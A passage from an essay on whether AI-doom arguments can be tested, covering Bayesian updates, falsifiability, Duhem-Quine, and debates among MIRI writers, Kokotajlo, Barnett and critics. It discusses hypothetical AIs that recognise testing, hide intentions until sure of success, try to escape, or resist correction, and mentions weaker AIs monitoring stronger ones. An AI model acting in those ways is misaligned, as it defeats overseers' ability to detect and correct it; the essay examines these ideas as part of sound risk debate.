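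This is a good defense of the first critical try, but the earlier evidence still has some value. Barnett and his co-authors point out that there is a wide range between having no power and being able to take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through this range, which would let people see problems and correct them. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle of it, since nobody could easily shut the company down but it couldn't wipe out humanity.

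An AI in that range would have something to gain from misbehaving, so its good behavior would be stronger evidence against the pessimists' view than a chatbot's. Suppose good behavior had a 50% chance under the pessimists' view and was certain under the rival view. Someone who was 95% confident in the pessimists' view would then drop to about 90.5% after seeing the AI behave well. In his exchange with Carlsmith, Soares expected very few AIs to be dangerous on a large scale without also being able to kill everyone. He would therefore expect little time for such tests. That is also a prediction about what happens before doom, and it would be wrong if AIs spent many years in that range.

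Another obstacle is that a capable AI may realize it is being tested. S.K. thinks current models probably realize this already. An AI that waits to act until it is sure of success would then look exactly like a safe one, unless researchers can find out what it is thinking.

One commenter argued that some claims about AI could be true and still fail in every experiment people can run. The example was the claim that if an AI pursues almost any goal people can specify, and does so well enough, everyone dies. In a simulated world simple enough for an experiment, the programmer can write a formula that checks whether the simulated people are dead and heavily penalizes the AI if they are. Nobody has such a formula for the real world. The commenter concluded that the lack of a convincing experiment shouldn't lower anyone's estimate of the risk, but didn't claim that it should raise the estimate.

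Kokotajlo similarly argued that if the pessimists and their opponents expect to see the same things until it is too late, neither view can be tested before then, so it makes no sense to reject only one of them as untestable. Someone objected that falsifiability isn't always symmetric. If Jesus returns tomorrow, that refutes the claim that he never will, but if he doesn't, that refutes neither this claim nor its opposite. Kokotajlo answered that each day without a return is still slight evidence that he never will.

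He is right that being hard to test doesn't make a claim false, but it does undermine confidence. Another participant said that a claim deserves suspicion when it is both practically unfalsifiable and made with high confidence. Someone who puts the probability of doom at 30% can say that the important evidence hasn't arrived yet. Someone who puts it at 95% or 0.1% has to explain where their confidence came from without that evidence.

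Several readers of the Mechanize essay gave theory as the explanation. One objected that insisting on experimental evidence is a choice about what counts as evidence, and that Yudkowsky had anticipated this demand in his early writings. Another said that if people can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a smarter AI will find it too. This reader also complained that when researchers produce deception in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial.

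These replies justify concern more than near-certainty. An engineer can know from calculation alone that a bridge will fall, but only because people have tested the strength of steel and the laws of mechanics many times. A pessimist's argument from the way training shapes an AI's goals may be valid, but its claim about training still needs evidence.

### What would change their minds

MIRI writers have named some things that would make them more hopeful. Soares said that humanity would have to become much more competent about AGI very quickly, and Bensinger said he would be optimistic if AGI were 200 years away. People could observe that rise in competence and might find evidence that AGI is that distant, but neither would show that the theory of AI is wrong, because someone could become hopeful for either reason and still believe that a superintelligence built with today's methods would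 kill everyone.

Yudkowsky gave an answer about AI itself. He told Ngo that he would learn exciting new facts from an AI that solved hard problems without searching for high-scoring actions. He also said, "There is something forbidden in my model that is not forbidden in yours," meaning Ngo's hope that Yudkowsky's argument about goal-seeking might turn out to be wrong or less important than Yudkowsky thinks. This is the right kind of answer, because a view that rules something out can be falsified. However, the test is hard to apply. AIs now make new mathematical discoveries, but the two sides would first have to agree on how to tell whether such an AI is searching in Yudkowsky's sense.

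Kokotajlo describes his view as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, and he gives a clearer account of how evidence changed it. He has become more hopeful about the technical side of alignment several times. One reason is that AIs learned a lot about the world before they became good at pursuing goals, which gives researchers time to study them and use weaker AIs to watch stronger ones. Meanwhile, he came to expect AGI sooner, and what he saw of OpenAI made him less hopeful about how much people would coordinate and invest in safety. His p(doom) remained above 50%.

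His separate estimates show that evidence moved him in both directions, though someone who looked only at that total might conclude that evidence has little effect on him. A pessimist who gives only an overall level of confidence can't answer the charge this way. This is a good reason to divide the case, even for someone who distrusts multiplying the parts.

### Which assumption takes the blame

We can't always test one part of a theory alone. In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a single hypothesis, because any prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and many other things. When the prediction fails, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the idea in 1951, arguing that people's beliefs about the world are tested against experience together,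 so a person can keep any one of them by changing others.

Astronomers have rescued a theory in this way with mixed results. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that all the planets were known. He calculated where another planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. He later tried to explain the drift in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody confirmed that Vulcan existed, and Einstein later explained the drift with a new theory of gravity. Both attempts were reasonable at the time, because each predicted something that observers could look for and fail to find.

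Wentworth did the same when he said that a bacterium's apparent waste must serve some hidden purpose, and that failing to find one would count heavily against the theory. The pessimists' explanation of why chatbots behave well also meets this standard if it comes with a prediction, such as that AIs will behave worse as they gain real chances to escape. Without a prediction, the explanation only protects the theory from evidence against it.

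AI developed differently from what Yudkowsky had expected, and he had to decide what to blame. He had written a lot about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself smarter and so becomes better at making itself smarter, but much of the progress came instead from companies using far more computing power. He told Ngo that his arguments about self-improvement had been right, but that other things were also true and happened first. Ngo replied that the arguments needed the extra premise that nothing else would make self-improvement much less relevant. With that premise included, he said, the argument was incorrect, rather than correct but about the wrong subject. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should learn to state such premises explicitly.

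Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, the 2025 review that Harms was answering, thinks this has happened too often. She worries about superintelligent AI herself but calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". In 2006, she writes, Yudkowsky assumed that people would craft AIs by hand and expected an AI's values to change drastically as it improved itself. In the book, the conclusion is the same even though the technology is completely different, and the reason to expect alien values is now that companies grow AIs. Yudkowsky had also predicted that AIs would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but they have spent years there.

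Harms replied that the case doesn't depend on a sudden explosion of intelligence. The book's story deliberately leaves one out, and even if progress is fairly slow, he writes, "the likeliest outcome is still catastrophe". But an outcome can be the most likely one at 60%, which isn't near-certainty. Suppose someone thought that a sudden explosion was 80% likely, and that doom was 99% likely with one and 80% likely without. Their overall probability of doom would be about 95%. If they then learned that there wouldn't be an explosion, they should lower it to 80%. To stay at 95%, they would need to think that doom is 95% likely even with slow progress, and a critic can fairly ask whether they thought so before.

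Readers who meet the whole view at once find it harder to change one assumption at a time. Sigal Samuel described this in her 2025 Vox essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*. Reading Yudkowsky and Soares, and then the people who see AI as normal technology, like electricity, reminded her of the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck, because she could see each view but not both together. She describes a worldview as made of assumptions, evidence, ways of interpreting evidence, ways of making predictions, and values. Because these interlock, an outsider may not notice that one of them is faulty, and the whole can seem more plausible than it is.

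Samuel makes this charge against both views, so it isn't a reason to prefer the normal one. She suggests examining each story piece by piece. This is compatible with Duhem and Quine's point that a claim such as "training doesn't give an AI the intended goals" predicts nothing until someone adds assumptions about how capable the AI is, what it knows and what it could gain. Pessimists can state those assumptions alongside the claim and say what they predict together.

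Bensinger published five premises, so the charge that pessimists never state the parts of their case is false. Critics have also found parts to dispute without much help, as Kraus did with three questions in Lawfare and Bentham's Bulldog with five stages. But there are still few estimates of how likely the next AIs are to behave in particular ways if the pessimists are right, and applying Bayes' rule requires such estimates.

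Barnett and Kokotajlo came close to supplying a test. Barnett predicted that over the next few years, AIs trained with 10 to 1,000 times more computing power would become much better at pursuing goals while remaining about as willing to accept correction. Kokotajlo thought that present methods of making AIs accept correction probably wouldn't work on AIs like that. He asked whether they could find something to bet on, though he suspected that their predictions wouldn't differ until after the point of no return. Barnett thought betting was overrated if Kokotajlo expected that point so soon, and preferred to wait for events to prove him right.
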